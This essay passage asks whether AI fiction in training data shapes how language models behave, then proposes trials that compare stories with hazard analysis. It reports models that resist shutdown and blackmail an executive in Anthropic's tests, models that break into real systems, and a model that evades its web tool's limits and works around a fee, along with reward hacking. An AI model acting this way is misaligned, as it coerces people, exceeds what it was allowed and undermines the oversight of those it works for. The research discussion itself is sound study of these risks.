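The workshop produced *What 2026 looks like*, which people have since scored and which led to *AI 2027*. That is more evidence of use than the Red Team or iKnow has published, but it comes from one author, who knew the subject unusually well. AI Impacts also hoped to find recurring themes in the stories and to reduce bias by covering more of the range of plausible futures. Someone could test whether the criticism helped by comparing the first drafts with the revised ones and counting the failures that only a critic had noticed.

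## Language models that learn from stories about AI

Once published, vignettes like those from the AI Impacts workshop can become training data for AI. A language model first learns to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, in a stage called *pretraining*. That text includes novels, plot summaries, news reports and essays about AI going wrong. If the model later behaves like a machine in a story, the author may have understood how such machines fail, or the model may be imitating text it was trained on. If it is imitating, the story helped cause the failure, and the resemblance does not show foresight.

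In *the void*, the essayist nostalgebraist (2025) argues that AI characters are especially open to this kind of influence. As *Jan's Shortform* summarises the argument, the first assistant models had to predict how a helpful AI assistant would behave, although their training text contained no such assistants. Later text about AI helps define that character, and safety researchers have written a lot of text in which it turns on people. However, in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, the Google DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner says the danger is still "pretty hypothetical".

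### Blackmail at a made-up company

The best-known case of a model acting like a fictional villain comes from tests that Anthropic published in 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*. In a fictional company, an AI called Alex reads and sends email, with instructions to serve American interests. Alex learns from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will wipe it at 5 p.m. and replace it with a system that has different goals. It also learns that he is having an affair.

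Anthropic ran 16 leading models in Alex's role, 100 times each. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and GPT-4o in 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4 still used blackmail in 86 per cent of runs when it had no assigned goal and its replacement shared the company's aims.

### What the good stories changed

A year later, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) described Anthropic's search for the cause. The researchers had considered three hypotheses. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded the behavior. Training for other purposes might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

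They now think the gaps in safety training were largely responsible. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, the vast majority of its safety examples were ordinary chats in which the AI had no tools such as an email account. Kutasov and colleagues guess that, with few examples of using tools safely to draw on, Claude took the prompt for the beginning of a dramatic science fiction story and continued it the way such stories usually go.

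One test result is consistent with this suggestion. When given a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often if the scenario gave the AI a random name instead of Claude. Its safety training seems to depend partly on the name. But it still misbehaved quite often under its own name, and the result does not show where the model got its expectations of other AIs.

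Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change those expectations by training on stories about AIs that behave in line with Claude's constitution. A model wrote the stories, and none was specifically about blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these stories, followed by ordinary chat examples, significantly reduced misconduct compared with the chat examples alone. Training on a much larger set, which combined documents about the constitution with stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

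That last figure doesn't isolate the effect of fiction, because the documents included imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. When the researchers added about 12,000 stories to documents they were already using, misconduct fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, which is a better guide to the effect of fiction. These stories described the AI's reasoning and showed it setting boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether these details mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked as well.

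Stories about good AIs reduced misconduct in these tests, but it is an inference that science fiction about bad AIs caused it. Kutasov and colleagues write only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, and they did not test this by training a version of Claude without it. The success of the good stories doesn't establish the cause either, because a remedy can work without reversing what caused the problem. Training on just 3 million tokens of chats in which Claude advises a user about an ethical dilemma reduced Sonnet 4's average misconduct on three tests from 22 to about 1 per cent, but this doesn't show that Claude had misbehaved because it had read too much bad advice.

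*Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (Finn, 2026) describes thousands of novels, scripts and other works as scary bedtime stories for the models because they repeat our myths about AI. Claude may well have learned from them, but threatening to expose an executive's affair is a plot from crime fiction, where the blackmailer is usually human, so a model could have learned it without reading any stories about AI.

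### Models raised on different texts

Testing the cause directly requires training models from scratch on different texts. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), using models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, but each still cost about $35,000 to train.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the material about AI removed. They trained others on ordinary text plus millions of machine-written documents in which AIs in high-stakes situations behaved either well or badly. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text when added throughout training. For some versions, the researchers added them only in a short final stage, where they made up half of that stage's text.

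The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions that described a situation and offered one good and one bad action. They had written training documents about situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. They wrote none for the other 1,503, to test whether any effect carried over to them. Finally, the models went through the same *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The table gives the percentage of bad choices. For the last column, the researchers instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

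| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Questions without | With matching documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Bad conduct added throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Bad conduct added at the end | 74 | 68 | 43 |
| Good conduct added throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Good conduct added at the end | 1 | 1 | 9 |

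Good examples had the clearest effect, cutting bad choices from 45 to 9 per cent, and the improvement persisted after post-training. Bad examples had a small effect when they were spread throughout training, and it did not carry over to the other questions. They had a large effect when they were concentrated at the end of training, and part of it persisted after post-training.

The 45 per cent for the model trained on ordinary web text is weak evidence that such text gives a model a bad character, because guessing would score 50. That model also had the strongest tendency to pick whichever option came first, which pushed its score towards 50 because the researchers asked each question in both orders. The 74 per cent is much better evidence that text can give a model a bad character.

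After post-training, the model that had seen bad conduct throughout pretraining unexpectedly chose badly less often than the one trained on ordinary text, 21 per cent of the time against 34. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has already seen examples of it. If so, removing dark stories from the training text could make models behave worse. But they could afford only one training run per condition, so chance may explain the difference.

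None of these comparisons separates fiction from other writing. The filter that removed text about AI looked for "OpenAI" and "large language models" as well as "HAL 9000" and "Skynet", and it caught a news report about a Pentagon advisory board's meeting on ethics. The added documents were also a mixture of research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. The experiment shows that writing about AI can influence a model's choices, but not how much of that influence comes from fiction.

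In a side experiment, Tice and colleagues trained models on fiction alone. They used old novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and stories about an invented entity with an admirable character. Both kinds of fiction worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes situations. The researchers point out that much of a story's text is scenery, plot and other characters, and that the documents closely resembled the test questions. Anthropic's stories may have worked because its models were larger or because the stories followed the constitution.

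### Whether later training washes it out

In a reply to nostalgebraist, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed with most of the essay but doubted that talk of AI risk does much harm, because post-training far outweighs whatever a model picks up beforehand. In his toy example, a model has either a good or a bad character, and text about AI dangers might raise the odds of a bad one by a couple of bits, or about fourfold. If post-training then divided those odds by a million, they would end up at four in a million instead of one in a million.

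Later results support this argument less than one might expect. Post-training narrowed the gap between Tice and colleagues' models but did not close it. However, that post-training was modest by industry standards, and its safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people, such as requests for dangerous information. Kutasov and colleagues, including Hubinger, found that the benefit of the constitution documents also persisted through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards.

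In another reply, the researcher Sam Marks gives a better reason for doubt. Developers can't always tell when a model has cheated, so they will sometimes reward it for cheating, and this training encourages the model to misbehave whatever it has read. Kutasov and colleagues accept a similar limit and don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training encourages cheating.

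Another possible explanation is that the models share HAL's problem of contradictory orders, rather than copying HAL. In *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, Hryszko (2026) argues that developers create a similar contradiction by training models both to please users and to suspect them of disguised attacks. He tested four models in 3,000 trials, changing only how the instructions described the relationship between the AI and the people it worked with. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model that misbehaved often enough to measure, coercive answers fell from 41.5 to 19 per cent when the description changed.

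If Hryszko is right about the cause, Clarke deserves credit for describing a mechanism. But the experiment can't distinguish that cause from imitation, because friendlier instructions may also make the prompt read like the opening of a friendlier story. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to vary the contradictory training itself.

### Which resemblances still count

A machine's failure that resembles one in a story is weaker evidence for the author's theory if the machine could have copied the story. Suppose the author has a theory about why machines go wrong, and a particular failure has a 50 per cent chance of appearing if the theory is right and a 5 per cent chance if it is wrong. Seeing that failure in a machine that has read nothing multiplies the odds in favour of the theory by ten. Now suppose the machine has read the story and has a 40 per cent chance of copying the failure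 whether or not the theory is right. The chance of seeing the failure becomes 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70 if the theory is right and 1 − 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.43 if it is wrong, so seeing it multiplies the odds by only about 1.6.

Older systems therefore provide better evidence. Neither the agent that ran past the coin in Langosco and colleagues' video game nor OpenAI's boat-racing agent was trained on "Watchbird". Imitation is also a less likely explanation when investigators can trace a failure to a particular part of training. GPT-4o, for instance, did not need training on "Liar!" to respond to a reward signal based on users' clicks.

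A language model may have been trained on the stories its failures resemble, so the details of a failure can help show whether it was copied. A copied failure should resemble the story on the surface, while one that arises independently may share only the cause. Chatbots that refuse to explain how to kill a Python process resemble Sheckley's watchbirds because both apply the idea of killing too broadly, but his plot doesn't involve software, so the chatbots probably didn't copy it. A model that threatens the man about to disconnect it is poor evidence that writers foresaw the failure, because it could have copied the scene from their stories.

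Some AI conduct resembles no famous science fiction plot, so we can't blame the genre for causing it or credit it with predicting it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a fee for data, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web tool.

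Emergent misalignment also does not seem to depend on text about AI. Tice and colleagues further trained their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. All the models they tested became broadly misaligned, including the one whose earlier training data had been filtered to contain very little about AI. That model might still have been imitating human villains, since the filter did not remove text about them.

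### Tests that read like thrillers

Anthropic's blackmail scenario reads like a thriller partly because its designers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. The emails imply that colleagues have already failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody can reach the chief executive and that Kyle's likely successors agree with him. Anthropic acknowledges that a model may be inclined to use the affair simply because the emails mention it. It calls this possible effect "Chekhov's gun", after the playwright's rule that a gun on stage should eventually go off.

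*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research of this kind with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language, in which trainers unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. It argues that an elaborate scenario can show that a model is able to behave unethically but reveals little about how often it would do so elsewhere, just as playing a gangster convincingly doesn't make an actor more likely to hurt anyone after the performance.

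Anthropic also ran versions of the scenario with no threat to the AI and no conflict over goals. No model resorted to blackmail in them, even though the compromising information was still available, so that information alone was not enough to prompt blackmail. But removing the threat and the conflict also removes the plot, so this control cannot distinguish a model that is protecting itself from one that is continuing a story.

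Another Anthropic experiment seems to count against the idea that the model was play-acting. When instructed to consider whether it was in a test, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. If it had been play-acting, it should have misbehaved more when it thought the situation was a test. But a model playing a character might also say the situation was real, because the character would.

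The researchers did not control what the model believed in those runs, and a later attempt to do so was inconclusive. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reran the scenario with a version of the open model Qwen3.6-27B. Without a statement in the prompt that the deployment was real, the model resorted to blackmail in 13 of 120 runs. With the statement, it did so in 8, 13 or 20 of 120 runs, depending on where the statement appeared. But the models in the study seldom suspected a test even without the statement, so the statement could do little to reduce suspicion.

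Test designers can reduce how much a plot hints at the "right" answer. *PRISON* (2025), a test of models' criminal potential based on ten crime films, includes as many films where the criminal succeeds as where the detective does, so that the endings don't steer the answers, though all ten are still crime films. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a more radical change, putting the same conflict in a dull setting. For example, a model might have instructions to recommend one dessert and information that another is better. If it wavers as much over desserts as over its own shutdown, the shutdown result is weak evidence of self-preservation.

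Staged tests can become stories. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) recounts how the historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4 had tricked a human into solving a puzzle for it by claiming to have poor eyesight. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested the website where the worker was hired and had done the browsing. Retellings like this can enter the training text of later models. Kutasov and colleagues could be sure that their models had not read about the blackmail tests, because pretraining had finished before Anthropic published them, but researchers cannot be sure of this with newer models.

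### Asking a model what could go wrong

Imitation also affects tools that ask a language model to imagine harms. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what usually comes next, so a request for an AI disaster tends to produce the disasters that people write about most. If a model describes a robot uprising in one answer out of ten and some unfamiliar fault in one out of a thousand, 100 answers will include about ten uprisings but have only about a 10 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of including the unfamiliar fault.

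In its instructions for generating training documents, Anthropic tells Claude never to use the names Chen, Johnson, Miller, Smith, Martinez, Sarah or Emily, which shows how strong such habits are. The blackmail scenario has both a Johnson and a Chen. To get enough variety, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude list about a hundred types of document and divide each into subtypes before writing any. A team looking for failures could use a grid like AHA!'s in the same way before asking for stories.

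Agreement between models is also poor confirmation, because they may have been trained on the same essays. Tice and colleagues' questions show how circular this can be, since Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them from texts on AI safety, including *AI 2027*. The questions therefore test models on dangers that people had already described.

### A copied failure can still do damage

If a model breaks into someone's systems, it matters little to them whether the model got the idea from a novel. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Believing they were in a simulation was no more of a safeguard here than it was with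 Claude Mythos 5, and it may have made the models bolder.

The comparison with an actor is therefore too reassuring, because a model playing a villain may have a working email account and could do real harm with it. Companies also use models in situations that resemble the start of a thriller, since ordinary business email contains secrets, rivalries and people about to lose their jobs.

How to fix a failure depends on its source. If models copy bad examples, better examples should help, and Tice and colleagues' results suggest that adding good ones works better than removing bad ones. In a comment on *the void*, janus argues that a model is brittle if its good behaviour depends on never meeting certain ideas, because it will meet them eventually. If the fault comes from a reward for finishing tasks at any cost, better stories will help much less, and developers will have to change the reward.

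The source of the behavior also matters for judging the storytellers. If Claude did learn to resist shutdown from novels, the novelists described the outcome in advance but got the cause wrong. No classic robot story seems to feature a machine that misbehaves because it has read stories about machines misbehaving.

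## How to test whether imaginative methods add foresight

Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which one group writes stories about how an AI system might fail, another analyses the same system for just as long, and judges later check both groups' predictions against the failures that occurred. The torpedo experiment came closest, but it included neither fiction nor hazard analysis. In a new trial, both groups would have to record their predictions before the outcomes were known, so that nobody could pick out the successes afterwards. The trial would also show how many failures the writers found that the analysts missed, which matters more to a developer than whether the writers are good forecasters.

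### What to count

An entry on a list should count as a *hit* only if it states the cause of a failure in advance and that cause turns out to be right. For example, "a hospital chatbot plays down symptoms because its developers trained it on patients' ratings, and patients prefer reassurance" could qualify because it would match very few accidents, whereas "a hospital chatbot harms a patient" would match almost any. Clarke's vague remark about "a higher level of values" would not count.

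The judges should not know which team wrote an entry. A novelist's style would reveal the source, so an editor would have to rewrite every entry in the same plain format. Even then, long lists will produce some hits by accident. With 60 entries and 20 failures, there are 1,200 possible pairs, and if the judges wrongly accept one pair in 200, they will record six false hits. Organisers can measure this error by mixing invented failures in with the real ones and counting how often the judges match entries to them.

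Matching risks across lists is hard even for people who know the subject. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, had two teams look for risks in a London service for patients taking the blood-thinning drug warfarin. When two of the researchers independently compared the teams' lists, their agreement was only 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, one list had "Unaware of patient transport needs" and the other had a failure to identify patients' special requirements, which partly overlap. The researchers eventually added a category for partial matches.

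*False alarms* are harder to define, because an entry that has not come true after two years may still do so, or a developer may have prevented it. It is safer to call such entries unconfirmed and report the list's *precision*, the share of its entries that became hits. Engineers could then test a random sample of the unconfirmed entries and count an entry as a false alarm if its mechanism does not work.

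*Lead time* is the interval between the date of the list and the first public report of the failure. Østergaard's editorial on chatbots and delusions had a lead time of nearly two years, which would have been long enough to design a test. A correct warning that arrives two days before a release is much less useful.

A list's *recall* is the share of actual failures that it includes. *Added recall* is the share of actual failures that one method's list includes but the comparison method's list does not. Added recall is the best single measure of whether imagination finds failures that analysis misses.

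### Running the trial

The organisers would choose several AI systems close to release, such as a coding agent, a companion app and a program that ranks hospital patients by urgency. One team would do a baseline hazard analysis of each system. The organisers would then randomly assign other teams to write short stories about the system, play a wargame about it or do another hazard analysis. Random assignment is essential because participants' knowledge may affect what they foresee more than the method does, as it probably did for Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario.

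All the teams would get the same technical description and the same number of hours, including time spent designing a game or turning a story into a list. Potts and colleagues gave one of their teams two hours and the other six, so it is hard to tell whether the longer list came from a better method. The teams would also need the same rules about using language models, because these could add familiar plots from their training text to every list.

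At the end, each team would record its entries in a standard form covering what fails, why, and what someone would see first. A trustee would keep the lists and publish a digital fingerprint of each, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes a word. Two years later, the judges would compare the entries with the failures that had occurred. An interim score after six months would also be sensible because AI products change so quickly.

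The trial would need many teams per method, because results vary even between teams using the same method. If added recall typically varies by 10 percentage points between such teams, the trial would need about 63 teams per method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points at the usual level of statistical significance. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 16. A trial of this size would be expensive, but RAND has already run hundreds of AI crisis simulations without such a comparison.

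### Three failures more, or four

Suppose 20 failures occur. The baseline analysts had listed 12 of them, a recall of 60 per cent. A team of writers had listed 8, including 5 that the analysts had also listed. The writers therefore add 3 failures, so their added recall is 3 ÷ 20, or 15 percentage points. Together, the two teams foresaw 15 of the 20.

Now suppose a second team of analysts, given the same hours as the writers, finds four failures that the first analysts missed. If the developer can afford only one more team, it should hire these analysts rather than the writers. Almost any extra search will find something, so almost any method will look useful if it is compared with no further work. The writers would have to find more failures than the second team of analysts, or at least different ones.

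The overlap also shows whether the writers were especially good at finding failures that analysts overlook. They listed 5 of the 12 failures that the first analysts found (42 per cent) and 3 of the 8 that those analysts missed (38 per cent). If they were, the second figure should be clearly higher than the first. With such small numbers, though, the difference between finding three of the eight and finding four could easily be luck.

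The time spent checking entries matters as well. If the writers made 60 entries, their 8 hits give a precision of 13 per cent. At half a day per entry, engineers would spend 30 days checking the list, or 10 days for each of the three new failures. If the second analysts made only 30 entries, checking would take 15 days, or less than 4 for each new failure. Studies of computer security already measure efficiency in a similar way. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, measured how many valid threats 57 computer science students found per hour, how many incorrect threats they reported, and how many real ones they missed.

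### How much hazard analysis misses

Writers would be competing with methods that are far from complete. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a plant's drawings section by section and asks what could cause deviations such as too much pressure or no flow. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists how each part or step could fail, then scores how severe, likely and detectable each failure would be.

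Engineers have known how to evaluate these methods for decades. In a 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas had people independently analyse the same workplace and compared their results with real accidents. The analyses had omissions, partly because the search procedures were more like rules of thumb than algorithms. In *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis*, Suokas (1988) proposed measuring the reliability, validity and coverage of such methods.

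*Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions* (Suokas and Pyy, 1988) examined 69 incidents, most from seven Finnish process plants. Suokas and Pyy judged that four methods, including HAZOP and FMEA, would have identified 55 per cent of the contributing causes. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the failures that two hospital FMEA teams had listed for two antibiotics with incidents staff had reported. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) made the same comparison for lung radiotherapy and cited a similar study by Yang and colleagues.

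| Study | What the researchers checked | Share the analysts covered |
|---|---|---|
| Suokas and Pyy | Causes of 69 industrial incidents | 55% |
| Shebl and colleagues | 22 incidents with two antibiotics | 59% |
| Yang and colleagues | 33 radiotherapy incidents | 61% |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | 38 radiotherapy incidents | 66% |

The figures probably overstate somewhat how much the methods find. Suokas and Pyy knew what had happened when they judged what a method would have found. Shebl and colleagues used incidents from the three years before the analysis, so the teams could have heard of some of them. Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018) write in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* that hindsight studies commonly find that analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios.

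Imaginative methods might help fill some of the gaps. Suokas and Pyy put the analytical methods' coverage at 66 per cent for physical equipment, 49 per cent for human actions and 33 per cent for management and information. The team that Gilmore and Rowbottom describe concentrated on things people might do wrong and neglected delays and things people might fail to do. Nine of the 13 incidents it missed were delays or problems with appointments. A story about a patient waiting for treatment would probably include such problems. But the analysts could also look for them, at less expense than hiring a novelist, by adding "What if this happens late, or not at all?" to their standard questions.

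The results of these studies also depend on whether one counts incidents or failure modes. Of the nine antibiotic incidents that Shebl and colleagues' teams had not foreseen, seven were omitted doses, which count as one failure mode. Counting failure modes is fairer in a trial of foresight, because otherwise one popular product with a common fault could decide the result.

The writers' precision of 13 per cent also looks better when compared with real hazard analyses. Gilmore and Rowbottom's team listed 36 failure modes. Five of these accounted for 18 of the 25 incidents the team had foreseen, so the other seven incidents came from at most seven other failure modes. Therefore at most 12 of the 36, or a third, led to a reported incident in two years. The remaining entries were not necessarily wrong, since the hospital already had checks against many of them.

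Computer security researchers have come closer to comparing imagination with analysis directly. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) describes a study in which more than 250 people looked for threats to a drone system and an aircraft maintenance app. Some teams went through the system part by part using STRIDE, a Microsoft method. Others brainstormed with Security Cards, which prompt players to think about attackers' motives, resources and methods, and about who might be hurt. A third group invented detailed attackers, such as a bitter former contractor who wants to flood parks with sewage.

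Teams using the cards found the most types of threat, but their results varied a lot from team to team. Teams that invented attackers found a narrower range of threats and had the most consistent results. No method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. However, threats were judged against a list that professionals had identified, so when a team reported one that wasn't on the list, Mead could not tell whether it was a false alarm or just unusual. Such a study can show that imaginative novices approach the experts' list, but not that they surpass it.

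Some comparisons score one method against another, without even a partial list of the real causes to check against. In *Results Matter*, MacGregor reports that HAZOP teams at two oil and gas facilities listed 63 and 56 per cent as many causes of accidents as a rival method that MacGregor champions. In one part of a plant, HAZOP scored 115 per cent, so the figure can't be the share of real causes found. The HAZOP teams also listed causes that only people who worked at the plants could have known about, such as problems with the placement of equipment.

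### Where the answers come from

A trial of AI foresight would need a list of the failures that occurred. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather reports of harm, largely from the news. These collections are useful, but their coverage is uneven because journalists are more likely to hear about a chatbot that insults a customer than about a model that quietly gives worse advice to some patients. Reports also tend to describe the harm in more detail than the cause, and the judges need to know the cause. Google's accident with the penalty on written reasoning hurt nobody outside the company, and outsiders know about it only because Google published an account.

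Hospital databases have similar gaps even though staff can report incidents easily. Physicists and radiographers reported all 38 incidents in Gilmore and Rowbottom's study, and doctors reported none. A trial could fill some of the gaps by asking participating developers to share internal incident records with the judges in confidence. The people who compile the answer key should work without seeing the teams' lists, or they may look harder for failures that somebody predicted.

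The accidents that investigators study are also a biased sample. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (2009) draws on investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board and covers 21 serious accidents. According to MacGregor, the most frequent contributing factor was that analysts had failed to identify a credible cause. When analysts do identify a cause, engineers often fix it and prevent the accident. Accident reports therefore make analysis look less effective than it is, and they would do the same to any imaginative method that people had acted on.

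Lists of risks can show that somebody had already thought of a failure, but not that it will happen. The MIT AI Risk Repository, first published in 2024, combined more than 700 risks from 43 earlier classifications. The judges could separately report any hits that were missing from every major list when the trial began, because these would be the strongest evidence of discovery.

Reading incident reports is also an inexpensive alternative to using writers or analysts. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a hospital system that passed incoming reports to the people responsible for a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In a little over 15 months, it helped them find 16 failure modes that they had overlooked. A trial could include a team that spends its allotted time reading about failures in similar products.

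### Estimating what nobody listed

Taylor argues in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* that analysts should know which types of hazard they have not investigated. Two lists of hazards cannot reveal what is missing from both, but the overlap between them can suggest how much is missing. Ecologists use this idea, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals. They might catch 40 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then catch 30 fish and find that 12, or 40 per cent, have marks. The 40 marked fish are then probably about 40 per cent of the population, so the lake should hold about 100 fish.

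The same calculation works for lists of failures. If one team lists 40 and another lists 30, with 12 in common, the estimated total is

N = (40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different failures, so about 42 of the estimated 100 are on neither. The Chapman formula, a common correction for small samples, gives a total of (41 × 31) ÷ 13 − 1, or about 97.

*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) reports that software engineers have used the method since Eick and colleagues treated the defects each inspector found as a catch. They applied it to 13 reviews of planned software features but could not check their estimates because they did not know the true number of defects.

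Potts and colleagues used this method on their two lists of clinic risks. The teams had found 61 and 72 risks, and less than half of either list was on the other. Counting partial matches as half, the researchers estimated that there were 190 risks, including about 80 that neither team had found. The estimate depends heavily on how partial matches are counted. The same formula gives about 150 risks if they count in full and about 260 if they don't count at all.

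The method assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that a failure on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Shared plots break this assumption. If the writers and the analysts have all seen *The Terminator* and *2001*, both groups will list the failures in those films. If this raises the overlap from 12 to 20, the estimated total falls from 100 to 60, and the estimated number of unlisted failures falls from 42 to 10. The lists then look nearly complete only because the teams had the same ideas.

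Potts and colleagues' figure of 190 may be too low for the same reason. Both teams worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks and had the same facilitators. Neither team mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, even though the clinic takes blood samples. Because the diagram covered only tasks under the clinic's control, both teams also largely missed communication with other health services, which earlier investigations had identified as a key problem.

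Other errors make the estimate too high. If analysts mostly find technical faults and writers mostly find social ones, their lists will overlap less than independent lists would. Impossible failures also inflate the estimate. If 6 of the 30 failures on the second list are impossible, and none of them is on the first, the estimate should be (40 × 24) ÷ 12 = 80 rather than 100. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* gives a general rule for when one list is complete and correct, which is that the estimate is too high by a factor of 1 divided by the other list's precision. For the writers with 8 hits in 60 entries, that would be a factor of 7.5. The formula is therefore unsuitable for raw lists of imagined failures, at least until engineers have removed the impossible ones. A third list also helps, because it lets statisticians estimate some of the dependence between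 the other two.

For failures that show up in testing, probabilities may be more useful than counts. I. J. Good published a method in 1953, based on an idea of Turing's, for estimating the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of failures. If testers have recorded 1,000 failures and 20 of them are the only examples of their kind, the chance is about 2 per cent.

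*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the probability of meeting an unseen failure never rises as testing continues and eventually falls to zero. One condition is that testers try every kind of input users might provide, and that no kind is far rarer in testing than in use. The proof doesn't cover inputs that testers never try. Writers might be most useful for suggesting situations missing from the tests, rather than for predicting how a system will fail in them.

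### Staging the future

Some imagined failures depend mainly on how people behave, and researchers can test these without waiting two years. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Iyad Rahwan, Azim Shariff and Jean-François Bonnefon describe giving people a simulated technology, randomly varying some feature of it and measuring what they do. Their driverless-car studies, which began in 2016, found that people as citizens wanted the cars to save as many lives as possible in a crash, but as customers wanted cars that put passengers first. A manufacturer could learn from this, before selling any cars, that a design the public considers wrong might sell better.

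Other researchers had people play economic games with cooperative software. People cooperated with it less than with other people because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. In studies of robot bosses, experimenters watched through cameras and secretly controlled the robot's decisions to study how people obey a machine that nobody could yet build.

This could confirm some of the trial's entries early. Suppose a writer predicts that nurses will stop overruling a hospital's ranking program if they have to give a written reason each time. Researchers could build a mock-up, plant some obvious mistakes in the rankings and require a reason from half of the nurses. Within a week they would know whether the requirement has the predicted effect, at least in a laboratory.

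Rahwan and colleagues identify three threats to such experiments. Participants may not behave as real users would, the technology may turn out differently, and society may change in the meantime. Twenty years ago, for example, researchers asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to improve their minds, but the technology developed differently. Written descriptions are especially risky because participants may fill in the gaps with science fiction they know. The method also suits effects that appear quickly, since an afternoon's experiment can show whether nurses defer to a machine but not whether they lose their skills over five years.

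### Drawing old stories at random

A backward-looking study would give quicker results and could correct for hindsight selection. Admirers of "Liar!" and "Watchbird" don't know how many other stories in the same magazines described failures that never happened. To find out, researchers could randomly sample, say, 300 stories about thinking machines from the complete runs of *Astounding* and *Galaxy*, along with 300 technical papers and essays about computers from the same years.

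Readers unaware of the study's purpose would record every failure described in each text, along with its cause. A separate group would list real AI failures without looking at the texts. Judges would then match the two lists, again with some invented failures mixed in among the real ones. If 9 of the 300 stories matched a real failure, the rate would be 3 per cent. That rate would have to be compared with the rate for the papers and with how often the judges matched stories to the invented failures.

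This would still be weaker than a forward trial, because readers today know about sycophantic chatbots and may read the idea into an old story about a robot that tells white lies. A language model could read thousands of stories cheaply, but its training text also describes the recent failures, so it would have the same problem. It would need the full text of every story, because a model working from memory gave Sermanet and colleagues the wrong motive for Skynet.

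### Catastrophes and warnings that work

A two-year trial can provide almost no evidence about rare disasters. A catastrophe with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has a 98 per cent chance of not happening during the trial. If it doesn't happen, the results can't distinguish a writer who predicted it from one who invented something impossible. Counting all failures equally also lets a team do well by listing trivial ones. Judges could weight failures by severity, as long as they fix the weights before they know which team listed which failures. The weights might favour the analysts, since Gilmore and Rowbottom report that the incidents their team missed had low average severity.

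For predicted catastrophes, the judges could score the early steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks the path to an AI catastrophe into stages. An AI system starts a dangerous process, the process has real effects and spreads, attempts to stop it fail, and people can't recover. The paper requires separate evidence for each stage. For instance, if a writer predicted that a model would mistake a real target for a simulated one and that its attack would spread beyond anyone's control, Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project would confirm only the first prediction. Scoring the early steps can therefore show which writers understand how disasters begin, but not whether their predictions about the later stages are right.

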